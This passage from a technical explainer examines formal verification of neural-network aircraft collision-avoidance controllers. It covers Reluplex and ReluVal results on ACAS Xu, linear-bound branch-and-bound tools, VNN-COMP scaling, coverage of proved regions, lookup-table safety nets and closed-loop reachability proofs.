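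General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on the same networks. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit for each, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query. Two of the general-purpose solvers solved none, two solved two each, and a leading commercial optimiser solved three.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype, the first four on most or all of its 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The times are totals over the networks on which the search finished.

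| Property | What it requires | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same kind of intruder: clear of conflict never has the worst score | proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and flying towards the ownship: not clear of conflict | proved on 42 | 7.8 hours |
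| 4 | Intruder close ahead and flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | undecided | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | counterexample | 11 hours |
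| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away after strong left: clear of conflict | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 property-network pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 undecided. The finished searches took about ten days in total.

The exact definitions are narrower than these short descriptions suggest. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and nearly head-on, and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 ft/s or more. They are less than a second from meeting, so a proof that the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" checks its logic but is little evidence of whether the aircraft will miss each other. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed in its network's operating range, which made it much harder to prove or disprove.

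A counterexample doesn't always reveal a fault in the network either. The 35 failures of property 2 occurred because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the problem was with the property. The counterexample to property 8 was more serious, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so the verifier confirmed a known fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

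Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to $\delta$. They tried five values of $\delta$ at each of five arbitrary points on one network. At three of the points, they proved robustness for every value up to 0.1. At the other two, robustness failed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. At one of the robust points, the proof took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$, so enlarging the region on the same network made the proof about 2,400 times slower.

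### ReluVal

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) built a verifier, ReluVal, that uses symbolic bounds and splitting, as in the worked example, instead of the simplex search. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as combining search with reachability analysis, which bounds the outputs that a set of inputs can produce.

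ReluVal carries a lower and an upper formula for each neuron forward through the network. If a neuron is certainly active, ReluVal keeps both formulas. If it is certainly inactive, ReluVal replaces them with zero. If the neuron could be active or inactive, ReluVal sets the lower formula to zero and, where the upper formula could also be negative, replaces the upper formula with its largest numerical value. These replacements lose the connection with the inputs and make the final bounds wider.

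If the output bounds are tight enough, ReluVal has proved the property for the whole box. Otherwise, it tests a few points, such as the midpoint, for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the output over its current range. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, checking the two ends of that input's range is enough.

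Wang and colleagues proved that the excess width of the limits shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. For a range of width $w$ cut into $N$ equal parts, the excess is at most

$$\frac{2Lw}{N}$$

where $L$ measures how fast the computed limits can widen as the input range widens. A network with gentle slopes therefore needs fewer cuts. Each half is a separate problem, so ReluVal can use many processor cores at once, which is difficult with Reluplex.

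ReluVal was on average about 200 times faster than Reluplex on the ten properties from 2017 and five new ones. It took less than four hours to settle one property that Reluplex had left undecided after more than five days. Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. It could prove for only 39.4% of 5,000 test images that small changes to the pixels would not alter the network's answer. Cutting the input region into smaller boxes works well with five inputs, but there are far too many ways to cut it with 784.

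### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The leading current tools lose less information at the difficult neurons. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Two straight lines then enclose the bent graph of the ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Because both bounds are linear in $z$, the tool can carry them through the network while keeping them expressed in terms of the inputs.

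In the worked example, the second neuron has $z = x - 0.5$, $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$. Its output therefore lies between $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ and $0.5x$, which gives

$$x - 0.5x \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; x - \alpha(x - 0.5)$$

The left side, $0.5x$, is never negative, so $f(x) \ge 0$ follows for the whole region without any split. The right side reaches 1 when $\alpha = 0$, which is no better than interval arithmetic, but it is exactly 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$. With a good slope, we can prove in one step what plain intervals could not prove with any number of pieces.

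A real network has hundreds or thousands of these slopes, and the tool improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of stepwise optimisation that developers use to train networks. If the limits are still too wide, it turns to branch-and-bound:

1. Choose a neuron that could be active or inactive and treat the two cases separately. Each case is a branch.
2. Compute new limits for each branch, using the fact that the neuron's state is now known.
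3. Discard every branch whose limits prove the property, and split the remaining ones again.

Once every uncertain neuron on a branch has been split, the network is linear there and the property is easy to check. The process therefore always ends, although it may take a very long time. For networks with few inputs, the tool can split the input ranges instead, as ReluVal does.

The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a way of including the splits when calculating the bounds. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that the α,β-CROWN team had just won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, for the fourth year in a row. It won again in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools now seem to be converging on linear bounds with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors.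 The other entries still use some older ideas. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds with the kind of case-splitting and conflict analysis that Reluplex used.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP, which in this case is an input that violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known algorithm solves every case of any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

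The proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one term true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$1 - \text{relu}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these values for all $n$ clauses, and the total reaches $n$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Further neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

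This result concerns the worst case as problems grow. As far as anyone knows, it rules out a verifier that is fast on all networks. But it does not set a size beyond which verification fails, or show that a network trained to imitate a smooth table of scores is anywhere near the worst case. The result also concerns finding exceptions to a property, so it does not guarantee that a short proof exists when the property is true. This is one reason proofs are harder to check than counterexamples.

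VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark, built in almost the same way as the theoretical proof, encodes 100 random 3-SAT problems, with up to 100 variables each, as small networks. In 2025, three tools settled all 100 problems, but nnenum settled only 44, although it settled every ACAS Xu problem. Another benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. On a mixture of originals and rewrites, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 problems. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how a network is built as well as on its size and what it computes.

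### Does verification scale?

In VNN-COMP 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five cases that Reluplex had left undecided. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The problems covered the ten properties from 2017, with properties 1 to 4 now applied to all 45 networks. Levy and Perl, in their proposal for statistical certificates, say that verification becomes intractable for networks beyond a few thousand neurons. Even if that is true, it doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 neurons each.

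At that time limit, the whole set takes at most six hours, whereas the smaller set took about ten days in 2017. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, since two of the three tools used a graphics processor and the third had 64 virtual processors. The choice of tool also matters, because the weakest entry settled only 110 of the problems.

Results for larger networks vary more. The table gives the number of problems that α,β-CROWN settled in 2025, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

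| Benchmark | Type of network | Trained numbers | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming functions | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CORA | small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
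| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

The claim does not hold for all networks. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and each filter produces a neuron for every position it covers in the image, so these networks have far more than a few thousand neurons. With 100 seconds allowed for each problem, α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties of them and found 29 counterexamples. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the tool would settle a larger share of problems on an unfiltered set of images.

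A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The CORA classifiers have only seven layers of 250 neurons, yet 27 of the 180 problems remained unsolved under that benchmark's deliberately short time limit. Networks with millions of parameters but few inputs were often easier. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs, the width of the region and the training method.

Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. But α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 29 of the problems, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs must be wrong. NNV's developers say that their entry included a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

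Levy and Perl's objection is stronger for large perception networks, because proofs about them usually cover tiny regions. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million trained parameters identify objects in images from a camera that moves slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further between frames. By contrast, property 7 for ACAS Xu covers a network's entire operating range.

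Perception also makes the property harder to write down. An engineer can describe "intruder within 400 ft, on the left" as limits on five numbers, but no simple set of limits on pixels describes every image that contains an aircraft. The LinearizeNN benchmark avoids this by joining the taxiing controller to a second network that generates the runway images. The inputs are then the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. This makes all 60 problems easy enough for six of the tools to settle, but the proofs apply to generated images and may not hold for real camera images.

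*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) says the organisers were due to present the next round of results in Lisbon in July 2026. Faster tools could settle more of the problems for image networks, but the count for ACAS Xu can't rise because several tools already settle every problem in that set.

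## Partial coverage and the regions left unproved

Many of the ACAS Xu properties that current tools settle quickly cover tiny parts of the input space. The property about a nearby intruder on the left limits each of the five inputs to a narrow range, and the resulting box is about one hundred-millionth of the network's operating range by volume. Premise 4 of the argument for verification requires wider coverage, so several groups have tried to map where a controller is safe instead of checking one hand-picked box at a time.

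### What "safe" means on a map of safe regions

One way to choose the regions is to cluster inputs whose correct answers are known. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes an experiment on the ACAS Xu prototype that began with 2,662,704 inputs, formed by combining values that the system's experts considered important. The team ran the network on all of them and checked the advisories, so each input had a known correct answer. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby inputs that shared the same answer. Each group defined a region with a centre and a radius, and Reluplex searched the region for any point with a different advisory.

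This produced 177 regions with a proof. In 125 of them, the network gives the correct advisory at every point. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call targeted safety. They compare it to a car that must never mistake a red traffic light for green, but may sometimes mistake green for yellow. Similarly, a proof that a network never advises a strong left turn in some region does not rule out that it wrongly advises a weak left turn there.

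One of the regions has its centre at $c = (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)$, with each input rescaled to a common range:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} |x_i - c_i| \le 0.28 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the advisory at } x \text{ is clear of conflict}$$

If each rescaled input spans a range of 1, the volume of this region is at most $(2 \times 0.28)^5 / 5!$, or about 0.05% of the network's input space. Even 177 separate regions of that size would cover only about 8% of one network's input space. The method also favours the easy parts of the space because it looks for dense groups of inputs with a single correct advisory. A region that is safe against every wrong advisory therefore cannot include a boundary where the correct advisory changes. Outside the proved regions, the team found inputs for which the network gave a strong right turn advisory when no turn was needed, and the developers confirmed that these were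 real errors.

A region is safe in this experiment if the network's advisory is correct there, whether or not the advisory keeps the aircraft apart. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead call an advisory safe in a given situation if a pilot who follows it cannot have an NMAC. They studied a version of the table-based ACAS Xa as part of its official development. Their model assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that changes only its vertical speed.

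Take an order to climb when the intruder is in level flight. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $r_v$ their closing speed, and $h$ the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship's at the start. Let $h_n(t)$ be the lowest altitude, measured the same way, that an obedient pilot could be at after $t$ seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every time $t$,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \text{ ft} \quad \text{or} \quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \text{ ft}$$

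Whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the ownship must be more than 100 ft above the intruder. The model assumes the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate, then climbs at least that fast.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 ft/s, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the pilot reacts at once, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft, so the advisory is safe only if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 ft apart. The model can also include a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and meanwhile accelerates the wrong way at up to a third of gravity. In the worst case, the ownship then needs 17 seconds, and the required distance grows to about 14,100 ft.

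Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that their formulas are correct for every distance, speed and altitude in a hybrid-systems model, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as new advisories. They then compared the formulas with the table's advisories at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points were "safe or unresolvable". At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was not provably safe although a better one was available.

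The 97.7% includes both the provably safe part of the table and situations that no advisory could make safe, for example because the aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre. The published results do not separate the two groups. Not all of the 15 billion counterexamples would end in a collision, because the model assumes that the pilot follows a single advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later.

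Some of the counterexamples did reveal faults. In one, the ownship is climbing and the intruder is descending, and they would pass through the same altitude well before they meet. The table issues a do-not-climb advisory, the ownship levels off, and the aircraft have an NMAC about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues later adapted the idea to neural networks, approximating the safe regions with straight-edged ones so that Reluplex could check whether a network ever gives an unsafe advisory.

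Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, set out to list every region where a network satisfies a given property. An exact list is too hard to compute for most networks, so their method, ε-ProVe, relies on sampling. It draws 3,500 random points from a box and labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if none do. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. If more than 0.5% of a box violated the property, the chance of missing every violation would be less than

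$$0.995^{3500} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

Even with thousands of boxes, the method gives at least 99.9% confidence that every box labelled safe satisfies the property in at least 99.5% of its volume. On one ACAS Xu network, it took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes for property 2, which says that the "clear of conflict" advisory should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The boxes covered 97.47% of the region where property 2 applies. In a separate test of a million random points from that region, 99.25% satisfied the property, so the boxes left out little of the safe area.

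A box that is "safe" in this sense can still contain counterexamples. Marzari and colleagues showed this on a small two-input network, where an exact method found violations in two of the 252 boxes labelled safe. The violations made up less than 0.05% of each of those two boxes. A list of safe boxes is useful for deciding where to retrain a network, but unlike a proof, it does not rule out a rare fatal error. Property 2 is also a weak guide to danger, since the violations from 2017 turned out to be acceptable.

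### Why volume is a poor measure of coverage

Coverage figures like these are shares of volume or of grid points, so they give every state equal weight, even though aircraft in real encounters reach some states more often than others. Suppose engineers prove a controller correct whenever the intruder is more than 1,215 ft away. The ACAS Xu prototype accepts distances up to 60,760 ft, so the proof covers 98% of its input space. Yet every NMAC occurs in the other 2%, because the aircraft must come within 500 ft of each other.

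The unproved part could also lie along the boundaries between advisories, where the two best scores are nearly equal and proofs are harder to find. Imagine a million encounters of 100 seconds each, with one decision per second. The network stays at clear of conflict throughout 900,000 of them and orders a turn in the other 100,000. As the advisory changes, 60,000 of these alerting encounters spend an average of three seconds in the unproved 2% of the space. The unproved share then depends on what we count:

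| What we count | Share that is unproved or enters the unproved part |
|---|---|
| Volume of the input space | 2% |
| Individual decisions | 0.18% |
| Encounters | 6% |
| Encounters in which the network orders a turn | 60% |

All four figures describe the same controller and the same proof. The last one matters most for safety because it concerns the encounters in which the system has to act. To calculate it, engineers need a model of how aircraft actually move near each other, like the encounter models used for simulation. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on traffic statistics, and a proof that covers enough of today's encounters may not cover enough after routes or aircraft types change.

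In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with lookup tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states that called for a turn. Most states need no turn, so an overall average would largely hide the lower agreement on turns.

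The size of the gap is less certain. Julian and colleagues trained their networks on a table of 120 million states and reported 90% to 94% agreement for turns. Each of the five tables in the 2026 comparison has about 90 million states, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues also counted each state once, so their percentages do not measure how often the networks err in flight.

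### How a safety net works

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest adding run-time guards, which detect inputs outside the proved regions and trigger a fail-safe action. A car can often brake, but an aircraft on a collision course has no equally safe default, because flying straight on may cause the collision. A safety net solves this by keeping the original table's answers as a fallback wherever the network is wrong or unproved, and using the network everywhere else.

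*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. Its method, as Christensen and colleagues describe it, cuts the input space into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. Julian and Kochenderfer had used similar cells in closed-loop proofs. For each box, a verifier checks whether the network's possible advisories are consistent with the table's. A fast method based on bounds handles most boxes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, try the rest. If no tool can confirm agreement in a box, the corresponding table entries go into the safety net.

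In flight, the system then follows these steps each time it needs an advisory:

1. It uses the time to loss of separation and the previous advisory to select a network and the matching list of exceptions.
2. A check module looks up the current state in the list.
3. If the state is on the list, the system issues the stored advisory from the table.
4. If it is not on the list, the system runs the network and issues the network's advisory.

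With this design, the only downside of a failed proof is extra memory use. If the verifier runs out of time on a box where the network is correct, the system stores a few table entries it didn't need. The verifier therefore doesn't have to be complete, but it does have to be sound, because a box wrongly reported as proved would leave the network's error uncorrected.

The 2021 study covered only part of the problem. It fixed the time to loss of vertical separation at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The two best network designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and storing the exceptions took only 162 kB and 39 kB.

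Later papers disagree about the size of the whole system. Boniol and colleagues put it at about 65 MB, while Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB for the networks in one design and 218 MB for those in the other. The 122 MB figure is hard to reconcile with the 53 kB that Boniol and colleagues give for a single network with 50 neurons per layer, so neither total is a reliable basis for comparison.

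Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the two open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every grid point of its lookup table and stored every point where the advisories differed, so they did not need a verifier. They trained each network five times and kept the best result. The table shows the final sizes in MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes).

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
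|---|---|---|
| Grid points in all subsystems | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The lists contain roughly 7,500 exceptions for HorizontalCAS and 810,000 for VerticalCAS. Each exception takes more than 200 bytes in the current format, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. Both systems respond in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and they are required to respond only once per second.

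Machine learning developers ordinarily hold back some data to test whether a network works on examples it wasn't trained on. Here the training data includes every grid point, so the designers want the network to memorise it. A poor network lengthens the exception list but doesn't make the final system less accurate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exactness meets several European certification objectives for machine learning.

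### What agreement with the table guarantees

The guarantee from 2026 applies at grid points. A real aircraft's state is almost never exactly on one, so the system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point before it consults the list or the network. The network therefore never receives an untested input, but the combined system treats all states that round to the same grid point as identical.

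This rounding can be coarse. Directions in the HorizontalCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder's bearing can shift by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 5,000 ft, that moves the intruder sideways by almost 400 ft, and an NMAC is defined as coming within 500 ft. The grid has no distances between 2,000 ft and 3,000 ft, so an intruder at 2,490 ft is rounded to 2,000 ft and one at 2,510 ft to 3,000 ft.

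The original table-based systems reduce this problem by interpolating, or blending the scores of the surrounding grid points. As a result, the 2026 safety net can disagree with the original system between grid points even though it matches the table exactly at each one. The 2021 approach is stronger in this respect because it proves agreement throughout continuous boxes, but the published result covers only one pair of speeds and one value of the time to loss of separation. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

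Jeannin and colleagues show that interpolating between the scores at a cell's corners can make an advisory the best one in the middle of the cell even though it isn't the best at any corner. They compared the ACAS Xa table with its safe regions only at grid points, so they could have missed unsafe advisories of this kind.

A network that agrees with a table is also only as safe as the table. A perfect safety net for the ACAS Xa table would have reproduced all 15 billion counterexamples that Jeannin and colleagues found, including the one in which levelling off leads to an NMAC. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 on the ACAS Xu tables and found that the tables violate some of them. For example, two of the five tables violate the property about a nearby intruder on the left. Katz and colleagues had proved this property for only one network, so the result need not contradict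 theirs.

As with property 2, a violation may mean that either the table or the property is wrong. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the written properties should count as the ground truth. Katz and colleagues note that a network that departs from the table can sometimes outperform it, because the network's output varies continuously. A safety net overrides the network even when the network's output is better than the table's.

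With a safety net, the question becomes whether the table is safe rather than whether the network is. This is progress if the table already has strong evidence behind it, such as the simulations and flight tests of ACAS Xa. That evidence applies to the combined system to the extent that the system behaves like the table, including between grid points.

### Whether the network is still needed

Christensen and colleagues' safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are about one-eighth and one-fifth the size of the original tables, which take up 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB. They describe the HorizontalCAS safety net as almost three orders of magnitude smaller than a 4 GiB table, but 4 GiB is the memory needed for the much larger ACAS Xu table.

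Even that comparison favours the safety net, because the original tables hold a score for every advisory. If all that matters is which advisory is best, one byte per grid point is enough. For HorizontalCAS this gives

$$40 \times 53{,}792 \times 1 \text{ byte} \approx 2.15 \text{ MB}$$

The list of advisories would be less than half the size of the safety net and exact at every grid point, with no network to train or certify. For VerticalCAS, the same calculation gives about 36 MB for the list, compared with 234 MB for the current safety net and roughly 21 MB for the proposed compact version. Only the compact version would use less memory than the list, and a little compression could shrink the list too.

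Boniol and colleagues have done this for larger ACAS Xu tables using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the input, with identical parts stored only once. Neighbouring states often have the same advisory, so many parts are identical. Each 944 MB table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB with every advisory unchanged. On four small embedded computers, the diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, 25 to 70 times faster than the network.

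The main reply in favour of networks is that the system needs the scores as well as the best advisory, to cope with noisy sensors and several intruders at once. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the 2021 study, lists encounters with several intruders as part of the system's intended function. Boniol and colleagues accept that their diagrams work only for a single intruder, and expect that adding scores would make the diagrams much larger.

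The 2026 safety nets don't supply the scores either. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to pick the best advisory and discarded the score values, which reduced the number of errors. They point out that this changes nothing at the grid points, but that is true only for a single intruder in a precisely known state. In that case, the one-byte list does the same job for HorizontalCAS in less space. For several intruders, neither design is sufficient as it stands.

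The networks from 2021 did learn the scores, but checking the best advisory does not show that the scores are accurate. Suppose the system adds up the costs for two intruders and chooses the advisory with the lowest total:

| | Weak left, table | Weak right, table | Weak left, network | Weak right, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A | 10 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Intruder B | 20 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
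| Total | 30 | 25 | 28 | 32 |

The network and the table give the same advisory for each intruder separately, left for A and right for B, so checking individual advisories would find no error. But when the scores are added, the table gives a right turn and the network gives a left turn. A safety net for several intruders would have to limit the errors in the scores or check the combined decisions. Either way, it would probably have to store more exceptions.

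Networks may still have an advantage for very large tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per subsystem, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. If the network were still wrong in 0.35% of states, each subsystem would have 4.2 million exceptions. At 21 bytes per exception (five 4-byte inputs and one byte for the advisory), the safety net for 40 subsystems would need about 3.5 GB. That is far less than the 48 GB needed for a plain list with one byte per state, but still too much for a flight computer with 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the size of a certified system.

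### Restricting the operating conditions

Engineers can also keep the aircraft out of unproved regions by narrowing the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system may be used, so that the existing proofs cover a larger share of it. For example, a proof that holds only at high ownship speeds could support using the controller on an aircraft that never flies slowly during an encounter.

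The operator can limit where and how the ownship flies, but has much less control over the intruder. Christensen and colleagues assume that their system operates in controlled European airspace where every aircraft broadcasts its position. Such rules exclude some intruders and make others easier to track, but they do not guarantee that an intruder will stay within a particular range of speeds or directions, especially in an emergency, when collision avoidance matters most.

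Restrictions can also be so tight that the system is of little use. The HorizontalCAS version in the 2026 study fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, whereas the ACAS Xu standard allows speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s). A simple range check can detect an input outside the permitted conditions, but it does not provide an advisory. If an aircraft leaves those conditions during an encounter, another system or a pilot has to take over with only seconds to act.

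## Proving that the aircraft do not collide

Katz and colleagues proved that one ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn whenever a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Premise 5 of the argument for verification requires the proved property to amount to safety, but this property is much weaker than that.

### Why a correct advisory can still end in a collision

The proof covers intruders 250 to 400 ft away, which is inside the 500 ft horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC has already happened by the time the network gives its correct advisory.

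Suppose the property also held for intruders much further away. An ownship flying at $v$ ft/s and turning at $u$ radians per second moves sideways in $t$ seconds by

$$\frac{v}{u}\,(1 - \cos ut)$$

At 200 ft/s, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second takes almost ten seconds to move the ownship 500 ft to the right. If the pilot starts the turn three seconds late, the ownship has moved only about 250 ft by the tenth second. The system issues a new advisory every second, and a later advisory can undo the turn. If the advisory changes to strong left after five seconds, the ownship has moved about 260 ft by the tenth second. If it alternates between right and left every second, the ownship has moved 52 ft by then.

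An alternating sequence would not violate the property that Katz and colleagues proved, because they proved it for only one network, and another network takes over after the first strong right advisory.

### How reachability analysis works

To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS using forward reachability, which computes every state that an encounter could lead to. Their method has six steps:

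1. Divide the space of possible states into small boxes, or cells.
2. For each cell, use ReluVal to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in it.
3. Mark the cells where an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate a region containing every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
5. Mark all the cells that overlap these regions as the new reachable set. Add the cells at the edge of the sensors' range, because another intruder could appear there at any moment.
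6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the set includes an NMAC cell or stops changing.

Step 4 needs limits on how the aircraft respond. In VerticalCAS, let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $v$ the ownship's climb rate and $a$ its acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a$$

For example, a cell might cover states where the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. If the network advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downwards at exactly 12.2 ft/s², the intruder will be between 204.1 and 216.1 ft above the ownship a second later. If the pilot's acceleration could be anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², the range widens to 201.6–218.6 ft.

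Separate ranges for $h'$ and $v'$ include combinations that cannot occur, since a pilot who accelerates harder changes both at once. Julian and Kochenderfer remove some of these combinations with the equation $2h' + v' = 2h - v$, in which the acceleration cancels out.

The method still marks states that no real encounter would reach. It treats every advisory found in a cell as possible at every point of that cell, and it marks a whole cell even if a region touches only its corner. This overapproximation contains every state the modelled aircraft can reach, so if it has no NMAC cell, no NMAC is possible in the model.

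An "unsafe" result is inconclusive, because the path to the NMAC cell may run through states that exist only in the approximation. Smaller cells reduce the problem but take longer to check.

### Why the proof has no time limit

In VerticalCAS, $\tau$ counts down the seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It then stays at zero, because the intruder may continue in the same direction at the same speed as the ownship. The aircraft may therefore have to stay vertically separated indefinitely, and no finite simulation can show that they will.

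Write $F$ for one round of steps 4 and 5, so that $R_{t+1} = F(R_t)$, where $R_t$ is the reachable set after $t$ seconds. Once $\tau$ is zero, $F$ is the same in every round. If the set then stops changing, so that $R_{t+1} = R_t$, it follows that

$$R_{t+2} = F(R_{t+1}) = F(R_t) = R_{t+1}$$

and the same holds for every later second. Everything that can happen from a state in the set leads back into the set. Mathematicians call such a set invariant. If it has no NMAC cell, the aircraft remain safe for as long as the model applies.

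In Julian and Kochenderfer's experiments, the set always settled eventually. Because the number of cells is finite, it could instead repeat in a cycle, and a cycle with no NMAC cell would also prove safety.

### Results for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, which were smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude. They used ReluVal to determine which advisories were possible in each cell, which took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 CPU-hours.

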